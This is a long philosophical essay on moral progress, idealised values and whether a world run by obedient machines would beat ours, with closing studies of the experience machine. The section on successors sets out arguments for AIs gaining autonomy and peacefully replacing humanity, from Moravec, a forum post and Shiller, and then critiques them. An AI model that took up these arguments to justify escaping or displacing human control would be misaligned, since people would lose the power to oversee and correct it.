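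Domestic refrigerators of the 1920s commonly used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia, all toxic gases, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would do the same job without burning or poisoning anyone in ordinary use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from radiation that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to restrict CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and they later strengthened the treaty to phase CFCs out.

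| Refrigerant | Problem it helped to solve | Problem it brought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride, ammonia | Spoiled food | Poisonous leaks |
| CFCs | Poisonous leaks | Loss of ozone |
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | Loss of ozone | Strong warming of the climate |
| Isobutane | Strong warming of the climate | Risk of fire |

If everyone who would be affected by refrigerants had met in 1930, with the best information then available, they would surely have endorsed CFCs. By the principles that Kellogg lists from Kitcher's book, their endorsement would have made the switch to CFCs a justified resolution. But Kitcher counts a change as progressive only if people would retain it through an indefinite series of later justified resolutions. People later had good reasons to abandon CFCs, so the switch would have been justified but not progressive.

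That verdict depends on how we describe the change. Later generations reversed it if it was a move from toxic gases to CFCs, but kept it if it was a move to refrigerators that could not poison a household. Kitcher's principles don't determine which description to use. Nobody can observe an endless series of future decisions, so any judgment that a new technology is progress is provisional.

In Jaeggi's terms, ozone loss was the first-order problem, and the second-order problem was whether governments and manufacturers could recognise their mistake and correct it. Many manufacturers disputed the science for years after 1974. But the treaty requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years in the light of new evidence, and in 2016 they amended it to cut back HFCs as well, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. Comparing the gases alone would not reveal this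 ability to correct later mistakes, which by Jaeggi's standard is the clearest progress in the history.

### Whether a solution is a solution for everyone

Refrigerants are an easy case because hardly anyone wants poisoning or skin cancer. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists who share a framework, which he called a paradigm, agree about which puzzles matter and what would solve them, while scientists with rival paradigms may disagree about both. Critics can raise the same difficulty about social problems. The farmer sees an uncleared hillside as a problem that a tree-felling machine would solve, but her neighbour sees the machine as the problem. If what counts as a problem depends on the framework, supporters of any framework can claim progress by solving the problems they recognise, and the pragmatist seems to be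 forced back to relativism.

A pragmatist can answer that frameworks are rarely so separate. Kuhn himself believed in scientific progress and thought that later theories are generally better at solving puzzles than earlier ones. Many complaints also arise before anyone has a theory about them. A family choking on sulphur dioxide has a problem whatever its members believe. Jaeggi grants that people recognise problems only through their society's norms, but she thinks we can still assess how a society deals with them. Anderson's tests also assess the process, so they do not require everyone to agree on the answer in advance.

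This reply answers the claim that rival frameworks have nothing in common, but it does not make the process neutral. Suppose a slaveholder refuses to include slaves in the conversation. Kitcher can say that excluding them defeats the purpose for which people invented morality, but the slaveholder may not care about that purpose, or may think it concerned only people like himself. If the pragmatist replies that slaves ought to be heard whatever the slaveholder thinks, a realist will say this is the sort of truth pragmatists hoped to avoid. The pragmatist can instead admit that inclusion is a value she holds and others may reject.

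The farmer and her neighbour could also meet every condition of the conversation and still disagree about what the hillside should look like. Kitcher asks them to look for an outcome both can tolerate, even if they don't both rank it first. They might settle on better seed and less farmland, which both already preferred to leaving things as they were. If no tolerable compromise exists, the method leaves the problem unsolved, though both understand it.

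### People and animals who cannot complain

The neighbour can complain about the felling machine, but the wolves on the hillside and the people who will live there in 2200 cannot. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports Kitcher's view that conversations about climate change must represent future generations, and that moral education should develop the imagination this requires. He regarded France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start.

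Someone therefore has to speak for those who are absent, and that delegate can only work with what is known at the time. In 1930, a delegate for the children of 1985 would probably have praised CFCs, expecting them to prevent poisonings, because nobody yet suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. Future people may also value things that nobody present has thought of, so their delegate has to guess what they will care about or decide what would be good for them regardless.

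Animals make this difficulty plainer. A delegate for caged hens can report signs of distress. If breeders produce hens that show no distress in cages, whether she considers the problem solved depends on whether she thinks hens need only be free from suffering, or that a hen misses something by never walking or scratching in the soil, even if it does not mind. She can't decide between these views by observing the hens more closely. She needs an account of what is good for hens, and the pragmatist had hoped to make progress without settling that kind of question first.

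The forest itself may have no interests to represent. If trees have no experiences, felling them can affect only people and animals, and the neighbour who values an untouched forest for its own sake has to object on his own behalf. A realist who holds Moore's early view will think this leaves something out, though someone who thinks only feeling creatures matter will disagree.

Delegates are still useful, because a poorly informed person who speaks for the hens will usually do better than a meeting that forgets them. But she has to go beyond recorded complaints and consider what the hens would object to if they could understand their situation.

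### What people would want after reflection

Kitcher relies on what people would conclude under better conditions than their own. Other philosophers make such idealised judgements the standard itself. In a 1952 paper, the American philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of an ideal observer. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. On this analysis, the valley's wild hillside would be better than the cleared one if such an observer preferred it. Firth had to exclude moral facts from the observer's knowledge, because otherwise the observer would only be reporting a standard that already existed.

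Ideal-adviser theories define what is good for each person as what a fully informed version of that person would want for her actual self. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on this view they are better for him. The theory refers to wants for the actual self because the two selves can have different needs. A person who already knew everything would have no use for a map, but would advise her lost former self to take one.

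These theories are still anti-realist by Street's definition, but under them people can be wrong about their own values. For example, the farmer may want to fell the forest but would oppose this if she learned that the bare hillside would flood her house. The theories also provide a reply to the example of the chemist who drugs the water supply. Villagers who approve of cruelty only because of the drug have not learned any fact or followed any argument, so their approval need not count as the result of reflection.

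In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity, looking for a goal that programmers could safely give to a powerful AI. LessWrong's reference entry of the same name illustrates his starting point with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. His volition, as distinct from his decision, is for box B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is would give him that box.

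According to LessWrong's explanation of the definition, the machine would predict what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. The definition cannot establish whether enough of them would converge.

Fred's case is much easier than humanity's because he has a fixed aim, and the helper only corrects his belief about how to achieve it. But someone who thinks faster, or becomes more like the person she wishes to be, may acquire different aims. The farmer may not have had a fixed aim all along, so her reflection might partly discover what she cares about and partly create it.

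Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, presses this point against people who treat an idealised self as the final authority. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and the person has only their present values to choose between them. The farmer might live in the forest for ten years and then study the history of famine, or do these in the opposite order. She might reflect alone or among friends, and keep her present temperament or become calmer. She could know everything about the results and still not know which process has the authority to determine what she should value.

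The difficulty can be stated more exactly. Let *V* be the farmer's present values, and let *P* and *Q* be two procedures for improving them. Suppose that:

- *P*(*V*) ranks the wild valley above the cleared one, and
- *Q*(*V*) ranks the cleared valley above the wild one.

She cannot ask her ideal self which procedure to trust, because each procedure gives her a different ideal self, and each self may endorse the procedure that produced it. If she uses her present values, *V*, to choose between procedures *P* and *Q*, then the values she hoped to correct determine how they are corrected. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish, but this requires the same choice between their present wishes and their idealised ones.

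A defender of idealised values might accept only the rankings on which all reasonable procedures agree. The farmer could then be confident that a flooded house is worse than a dry one, and leave the wild and cleared valleys unranked. She would still be using her present values to decide which procedures are reasonable, but for some corrections this is hardly a problem, because almost anyone who wants something has reason to prefer true beliefs about how to get it. It is much less obvious that she has reason to become calmer, or to defer to the values she would have after ten years in a forest.

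So the ideal adviser is most useful when the farmer's mistake is like Fred's, and least useful when she has to decide what to want. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often now. A realist may reply that the farmer should choose whichever procedure best reveals which valley really is better, but she would also have to use her present values to judge which procedure that is.

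## Whether a world run by controllable machines would be better than ours

In a world run by controllable machines, machines that reliably do what people tell them would do nearly all the work, including growing food, nursing the sick, building houses, doing research and repairing one another. Some arguments about whether this would be better than the present world should matter to almost anyone, while others succeed only if value judgements can be true regardless of what people think.

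### What "controllable" leaves open

Calling the machines controllable means assuming that they follow instructions and will keep following them however capable they become. As of 2026, nobody had achieved this kind of control over the most capable AI systems.

Even if somebody eventually achieved such control, we would still not know who would give the orders or what they would order. In the valley, the same machines might take instructions from a village assembly, from each household separately, or from one landowner. Perfectly controllable machines would plough up the common and lock the gates if the landowner told them to. The transformed world could therefore turn out in many different ways, some of them dreadful, so nobody can give a single verdict on whether it would be better than the present one.

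People who favour the transformed world usually have a good version of it in mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe one they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can join many different cultures, they bargain instead of fighting, and they have restored the natural environment. Animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

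### The case for such a world

The argument that a well-run transformed world would be better than ours has four premises:

1. Toil, disease and want are bad, and the machines would largely end them.
2. People would have more to choose from.
3. People's experiences could be far better than they are now.
4. People would not lose anything that matters as much as these gains.

The economist John Maynard Keynes made a version of the first claim during the Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He estimated that no period between 2000 BCE and 1700 CE had been more than about twice as prosperous as another, and that living standards in Europe and the United States had since risen about fourfold. He predicted that by 2030 living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. If people avoided major wars and rapid population growth,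 he thought, they would by then have solved, or nearly solved, "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. He expected three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to satisfy most people's remaining need to work.

Keynes was roughly right about how much incomes would grow, but he badly overestimated how far working hours would fall. Skidelsky (2024), in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, reports that average real income in rich countries has risen from about $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars, while the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. If income were proportional to hours, someone today could earn the 1930 income by working eight hours a week, and nearly twice that by working fifteen. Skidelsky thinks Keynes overlooked that people want what their neighbours have, that their jobs give them an identity, and that the gains from efficiency do not automatically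 reach everyone, which leaves many people unable to afford shorter hours.

Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they can satisfy only by getting ahead of others. Machines could meet the absolute needs of everyone in the valley, including food and housing, but they could not give each of two rivals the bigger house. Meeting everyone's absolute needs would still be an enormous improvement, and realists and subjectivists can both think so. A realist like Nagel would say that the burn patient's pain is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, while a subjectivist can point out that hardly anybody wants to be hungry, ill or exhausted.

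The premise about choice is less secure. New options are sure to help people only if they keep their old ones, and the transformed world removes some of those. A woman could still bake bread there every morning, but her village would no longer depend on her for it. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people would lose little by giving up their jobs, because modern labour markets make most work bad for workers, partly by giving employers too much power over them. He worries more about automation outside paid work. If machines also solve the scientific and moral problems that people now struggle with, people may still receive good things but no longer bring them about.

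In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) argues for better experiences through a letter to the reader from one of her possible future selves. He asks her to remember the best moment of her life and how quickly it faded into ordinary routine. To make such moments normal, he argues, technology would have to protect people from ageing and disease, expand their minds beyond those of any human genius, and raise their capacity for well-being.

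Anyone who ranks her best moments far above her ordinary ones already has a reason, by her own standards, to want more of them. But the future self writes, "What I have is not more of what you have." If that is true, the reader's best moments show that improvement is possible, but she can learn little from them about the value of something so different. Bostrom replies that the change can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. Gradual change is less frightening, but each step could please the person who had just taken it and still lead somewhere the original person would have rejected. Bostrom himself advises people to go slowly in engineering paradise until they are wise enough to do it well.

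Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a common-sense utopia might fall far short of what people could have achieved. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that one serious flaw can undermine the whole. If there were ten factors and a society scored 0.9 out of 1 on each, the product would be only about 0.35. A society could go wrong by filling itself with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, if those matter, or by spending its resources on friendship and knowledge, if only bliss matters. But they are comparing these societies with the best feasible future, and they accept that many futures that fall short of it would still be wonderful. They also regard the present as a moral catastrophe, not least because farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year. A transformed world could therefore waste most of its potential and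 still be much better than ours.

### A life in which nothing needs doing

Keynes looked forward to abundance "with dread". He thought people had evolved to struggle for subsistence and would lose their traditional purpose once the economic problem was solved. As evidence he mentioned the rich of his own day, most of whom he thought had failed to find a good use for their freedom, and the bored wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had household tasks because they were wealthy. He also quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever" in a heaven full of music, where she would have no part in the singing. Keynes remarked that life would be tolerable only for those who did sing, and that few people can.

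Keynes's evidence is weaker than it looks. The wives he had in mind faced barriers to most professions, so they suffered from exclusion as well as leisure. Unemployed people today also suffer from more than leisure. They lose income and standing while most of their neighbours keep working, and neither loss would occur in a world where nobody needed a job. Keynes himself expected later generations to manage better than the idle rich had.

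In a later book, *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what the point of human existence would be in a "solved world". Hammerton's (2024) review explains the book's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation would largely deal with the loss. In deep redundancy, even efforts at self-improvement become pointless. Nobody needs to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep and machines edit new knowledge straight into their brains.

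Bostrom takes a precise version of the worry from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines can produce everything of value better without human help, people in the solved world cannot meet this condition. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. He also suggests that machines could give them what he calls artificial purpose by setting them difficult, absorbing tasks.

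Danaher gives a similar answer, building on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who argued that people in utopia would play games. A mountaineer who could have taken a helicopter to the summit still achieves something by climbing. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the late 1990s, but people still play and admire one another's games. This is encouraging, but chess players also do things that are not games, such as looking after their children. It is less clear that games would be enough if every other activity were a game too.

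A better reply is that machines cannot take over some tasks, because their point depends on who does them. A machine could write a more graceful apology than the farmer could, but if her neighbour wants the farmer herself to be sorry, only she can provide that. The same is true of visiting a friend in hospital, keeping a promise and bringing up one's own children. As long as people want such things from each other, even a deeply redundant person has something to do that matters to somebody.

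Some critics will object to such a world however fulfilled its inhabitants feel. *Book Review*, an essay on *Deep Utopia* from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that advanced technology could easily make people feel that their lives were full of meaning. The remaining fear is that these feelings would be "objectively wrong and contemptible". Taken literally, that fear assumes realism, because it means a whole civilisation could be content with its life after full reflection and still be mistaken. The simpler fear of boredom and uselessness does not assume realism, because most people now want to be needed and can count the loss of being needed against the transformed world by their own values, even if its inhabitants would not miss it.

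### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen's early work held that growing productive power drives history. His later paper *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) instead defends a bias toward keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it. They may also value it because of its relation to them, as Cohen valued a pencil eraser that he had used for decades and would not have exchanged for a new one. He added more briefly that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

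Suppose the valley has an old covered market worth 10 on some scale of architectural and practical merit, and the machines could replace it with one worth 12. Someone who wants as much value as possible would replace it, but Cohen would keep it. If the new market were worth 40, he might accept the replacement. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which his essay appears, describes his bias toward keeping what exists as not absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. Without that weight, his view is hard to apply to the transformed world, because supporters of that world promise an improvement as large as an end to hunger and disease.

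A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they produce, can try to account for Cohen's point by counting history as part of the old market's value. If that history is worth 3, the market is worth 13 and should stay. According to *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), this strategy explains many of the cases that seem to support Cohen, though people may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historic things than to promote the value in them. If demolishing one old market were the only way to save two others just as old, someone who added up historic value would demolish it, while someone with Cohen's attitude might well refuse.

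Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and breaking those attachments is painful. Hardly anyone would trade a friend for a slightly better one, so the account draws on a feeling most people recognise, though that feeling may only be status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever already exists. But the account gives no reason to preserve things that nobody is attached to. The baker's great-grandchildren, having grown up with machines, may not miss the bakery at all. A conservative who still considered its disappearance a loss would have to say that the bakery deserved to survive regardless of how later generations felt, and a realist can defend that claim much more easily than a subjectivist can.

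In many cases, Cohen's view is a reason to change the machines' orders rather than do without them. Cheap labour makes preservation cheap, so machines could repair every thatched roof and record every dialect in the valley. But they could not preserve a practice that was valuable partly because people depended on it, such as a lifeboat crew's readiness to go out in a storm. The same problem arises for human nature. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, consider whether Cohen's bias challenges technologies that enhance people. Bostrom's second transformation, which enlarges the mind beyond any human genius, would be an extreme example of such enhancement.

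People can also value continuity without resisting change. Masny's *The Shape of History* compares a history that rises from hardship to flourishing with one that contains the same periods in reverse order. Most people prefer the rising one. Masny thinks they are usually right, but only when the pattern is connected to passing on and sustaining valuable parts of culture. He imagines people who live like mayflies, each generation dying without trace before the next is born. Their lives improve as storms and earthquakes gradually become rarer, but this history seems to him no better than its reverse. He says the same of a history in which fruit and vegetables slowly become tastier and nothing else changes.

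By this standard, a transformed world in which people continued the languages, sciences and friendships of the past would be better in one respect than an equally pleasant world without that continuity. A realist can treat this as a truth about the value of histories, but someone who merely wants her culture to continue has the same reason to prefer the world that continues it.

### Who gives the orders

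Even harsh rulers have always had to keep some of their subjects on their side, because they needed people to collect taxes and crush revolts. In the transformed world, machines could do both jobs for the landowner. The general argument that capability is useful for any end works when a single judge chooses the outcome, which might nearly be the case in a world of obedient machines. The outcome would then be good by the landowner's standards, but perhaps not by anyone else's.

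This worry is serious for two reasons. Nothing guarantees that the transformed world's wealth would be widely shared, and Skidelsky thinks Keynes went wrong partly by ignoring this. The first people to expand into space might also take resources that nobody could later redistribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a rule of first come, first served could leave control "concentrated among a tiny number of hands".

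Supporters can reply that generosity would cost such owners very little. If machines multiplied the world's output by a thousand and the owners gave away one per cent, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces today. That is a fair answer to the fear of poverty, but not to the complaint of villagers who receive food, houses and medicine only as long as the landowner feels like providing them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls such dependence domination. On his account, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes.

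The more promising reply is that reliable control could make power easier to divide. Machines that always follow instructions could be told to refuse any order that the village assembly had not approved, and they would do so more dependably than any human army has. But somebody would have to give that instruction before anyone else gave a different one, and a majority in the assembly could still use the machines against a minority.

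Skidelsky (2024), in *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, argues that nobody can bind superintelligent machines to an agreed morality, because people have not agreed on one. Controllable machines would not need one, since they would follow orders. But the people giving the orders would still disagree about morality, and they would have far more power to act on their views.

Nearly everyone dislikes being at another person's mercy, so this objection can persuade almost anyone without appealing to moral facts, except a person who expects to be in charge. If he still wants to rule after considering everything, only a realist, or an expressivist voicing her own condemnation, will call him mistaken, and he would still control the machines even if he were.

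### Machines that want to serve

If some of the machines had minds, ending human toil might depend on a new class of servants. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses the term "moral patients" for beings that matter for their own sake, as most people think humans and many animals do. It notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is acceptable to train AI systems that are moral patients to be willing servants.

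Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, thinks people may be permitted to build robots that serve them. He agrees that slavery is wrong whatever the slave is made of, but he understands slavery as forcing someone to work against their will. An engineer could instead design a robot from scratch to love doing laundry. That seems an odd thing to love, but Petersen observes that humans have odd tastes too, such as their devotion to tea. Similarly, people bred retrievers to enjoy fetching, and throwing a stick for a retriever does not wrong it.

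The obvious objection is that the same defence would allow people to breed contented human servants, like the lowest castes in *Brave New World*. Petersen also feels that this would be wrong, but finds it surprisingly hard to explain why in a way that also condemns making the robots.

- A follower of Kant cares about autonomy. If the robot is autonomous, people respect its ends by letting it do the laundry, and if it is not, they wrong it no more than they wrong a washing machine.
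- A follower of Aristotle may say that humans have a natural function which such breeding would thwart. But robots have no function except the one their designers give them.
- A follower of Mill may say that a life of laundry lacks the higher pleasures. But this robot would never have had a richer life, so the designers are only deciding whether to add a contented being to the world.

The last reply leads back to the problems that defeated Parfit, and Petersen admits that population ethics has no good answers.

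Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, thinks that creating machines that willingly serve us would impair their autonomy, by which he means their ability to govern themselves. He holds this view even in a case that concedes almost everything to defenders of the practice. The servants he imagines are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and are free to leave. They have wanted to serve since they first existed and have no desires unrelated to serving.

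Bales gives two reasons. The first is that everything the servant wants derives from what somebody else wants. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and it would want to stop if the human wanted it to. He compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes, her guests and even when to have sex entirely by her husband's wishes. She seems to lack self-respect even though she is content, and unlike the servant, she at least has some desires of her own to suppress.

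His other reason concerns where the desires came from. In an example by Alfred Mele, a dean admires Ann, a hard-working student, and secretly hypnotises the easy-going Beth into having the same values. Only Ann's values seem to be her own. Every human desire has outside causes too, so Bales needs to say which causes are objectionable. He suggests that an influence is illegitimate when it disrespects someone's agency, for example by shaping their whole will to suit other people's convenience. The argument doesn't apply to retrievers because they have many desires unrelated to their owners and their agency is much simpler.

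A defender can raise the non-identity problem again and answer that the servant has no complaint, since it would never have existed without the design. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may do her no harm and still wrong her. In a case from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. That seems plainly wrong even if the child's life is worth living and the couple would otherwise have had no children.

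Kavka's case shows that the fact that a life is worth living is not enough to excuse the people who created it. The case is less decisive about servants, because the child will presumably grow up wanting freedom and the servant never will. Bales would say that never wanting it is part of the damage. The two sides disagree about whether self-government is good for a being that doesn't want it. Bales holds that a certain kind of agency deserves respect wherever it occurs, though he admits that he may be projecting human concerns onto machines. He concludes that there is a strong reason not to create such servants, though other reasons could sometimes outweigh it.

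Someone who thinks that only the servant's own attitudes count will find nothing wrong with its life. An anti-realist who values independence can still object from her own values, just as Blackburn condemned cruelty even in a hypothetical world that approved of it. Current majority opinion does not settle the matter. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable* (2025) cites a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which Americans said both that sentient AIs would deserve respect and that they should remain subservient.

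The simplest way to avoid wronging the machines would be to build them without minds. Bales recommends either doing that or giving up willing servants, and thinks both would be difficult, since nobody has a firm theory of what gives a being moral status. Ensuring that the machines felt nothing might not be enough. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system without feelings could in principle be a person in John Rawls's political sense, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of its own good.

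Petersen also concedes that nobody could own his robots, that people should not thwart their rational desires, and that if a laundry robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it back to work would be slavery. On his terms, people could therefore control machines with minds only for as long as the machines wanted to be controlled. Their makers could ensure that they kept wanting this by designing the desire deeply enough, which is what Bales objects to.

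Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings, if they exist, might vastly outnumber biological ones, so treating them badly could outweigh every benefit to humans and make the transformed world worse than the present one. They also describe a risk in giving digital beings the vote. If these beings multiplied fast, they would soon control most of society, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might consider almost everything lost.

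### Successors in place of servants

Some people would welcome that second outcome. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. People would benefit from their labour for a while, but the machines would then leave to seek their own fortunes and humanity would fade away. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a forum post, defends a peaceful transition to a world dominated by AIs. It compares humans to aristocrats who adapted as their societies changed, and argues that individual people could still thrive on the wealth the AIs created. Its central principle is that people should not discriminate against intelligent beings because of the material they are made of.

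The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. People may become able to create artificial beings whose lives go much better than human lives.
3. The planet's resources are limited, so supporting more humans means supporting fewer of these beings.
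4. People would then have a strong moral reason to let humanity die out and leave the planet to them.

Suppose the planet can support ten billion humans at a well-being of 60, or ten billion artificial beings at 90. Parfit's principle for populations of equal size ranks the artificial world higher.

The harm to living people might not be small. Many of them want children and grandchildren, and Adams's idea of humanity's future as a shared project suggests that even people without children would lose something they care about. The artificial beings also might not feel anything. If they didn't, then on a view like Singer's their world would contain no well-being, however busy and intelligent it looked. Skidelsky complains that admirers of superintelligence identify humanity with intelligence alone and separate it from people's actual lives. These objections don't defeat Shiller's argument if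 the artificial beings have better lives and the last humans don't mind, but they make both conditions look hard to meet.

Bernard Williams rejected the standpoint from which such comparisons seem to favour replacing humans. In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he asked whether people's special concern for human beings is a prejudice like racism. He thought it foolish to defend that concern by claiming that humans matter most to the universe, since the universe has no point of view and nothing matters to it. In his view, human beings matter to us, and our ethical thinking is itself a human practice. Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that things will go better in this part of the universe once humans are gone. He thought the only question left for a person who heard their case would be whose side she was on.

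Peter Singer replied that people already use this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to demand loyalty and treat doubt as treason, and that a racist could ask it as easily as Williams did. Williams saw a difference, because racists usually feel obliged to invent reasons why the other group is inferior, whereas "she's a human being" seems to need no further support. People do talk this way, but that might only show how widely they share the prejudice. Williams's argument defends partiality more convincingly than it justifies ignoring others. A parent may save her own child first and still believe that other children matter. Likewise, someone loyal to humanity can refuse to give way to artificial beings without being free to mistreat them.

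It is also unclear who "we" are. If artificial beings spoke human languages, continued human sciences and remembered human history with affection, Moravec could say that they were on our side. Masny's idea that history matters through what people pass on gives this some support. Williams's loyalty need not depend on what we are made of, so the forum post's principle about materials does not by itself count against him. But beings with none of our attachments would be more like the aliens than like children, however happy they were. Someone who shares Williams's loyalty also has a reason to prefer controllable machines to successors, since people would still make the decisions.

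People who already care about well-being wherever it occurs can accept Shiller's ranking without realism, but telling people who don't care that they are making a mistake requires it. Williams relies only on an attachment that most humans have. But realism would not oblige anyone to side with the aliens. A realist who accepts Nagel's agent-relative reasons can agree that the artificial world would be better and still hold that humans are permitted to prefer their own.

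## What experiments show about judging unfamiliar worlds

People who compare a world run by machines with our own have to rely partly on how that world strikes them when they imagine it. Philosophers and psychologists have tested such reactions, often by changing a detail that should make no difference and checking whether people's judgments change.

### The experience machine

The best-known case is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It could stimulate a woman's brain so that she believed she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floated in a tank. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in for life, and assumed that they would refuse. He suggested that people want to do things, not just experience doing them, and that they also want to be a certain sort of person. He thought there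 was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave, kind or witty.

Nozick's example became a standard objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes for the person living it. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be the better choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that people's refusal to plug in does not by itself refute hedonism, because many people can value something that is not valuable. The more careful argument is that their refusal is best explained by their valuing contact with reality because it is good for them.

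Another explanation, which De Brigard (2010) offered in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, is that people tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. One group of 24 read that their real life was in a maximum security prison, another 24 read that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and a third group read nothing about the life outside.

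Reversing the story makes the machine the familiar option, so it may only bias the answers toward the machine instead. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to make neither option the familiar one. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. In one, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between the machine and reality for good, and will not remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

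Boris would give up a lot of pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who valued reality might advise him to take the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) returned to choices people make for themselves and varied what happened to their families.

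| Study | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers | Nozick's original case | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, prison outside | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, Monaco outside | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | Plug in yourself, family stays out | 140 | 42% |
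| Weijers | Plug in yourself, family and friends use their own machines | 101 | 68% |

The gap between 16 per cent in Nozick's case and 50 per cent in the Monaco case suggests that familiarity matters. But De Brigard did not test Nozick's original scenario on his own students, and his groups were very small. In Weijers's surveys, the figure rose from 16 to 55 per cent in three steps. Removing distractions from Nozick's story added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a past in both worlds added another 12. Only the last two changes were meant to reduce the preference for the familiar, so that preference explains at most part of the original refusal.

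Rowland's result looks like strong evidence that people value reality, but it may not show how much they value it. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that he did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good. He did ask them to explain their choices, though, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that Boris gives up nothing by living in reality in this version. Someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters should still choose reality, in case it matters too. The 90 per cent may therefore include people who care deeply about reality and others who hardly care at all.

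Weijers's later surveys suggest that many people who refuse Nozick's machine are thinking of their families. Far more participants plugged in when their relatives had gone into machines of their own, even though they would lose contact with their real relatives in either version. Other people refuse because they do not accept the terms of the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was true of about a third of the students who turned down the machine in Weijers's earlier study. Some, for instance, worried that it would break down. Philosophical training does not seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread the case in such a way, compared with 39 per cent of the other people who chose it.

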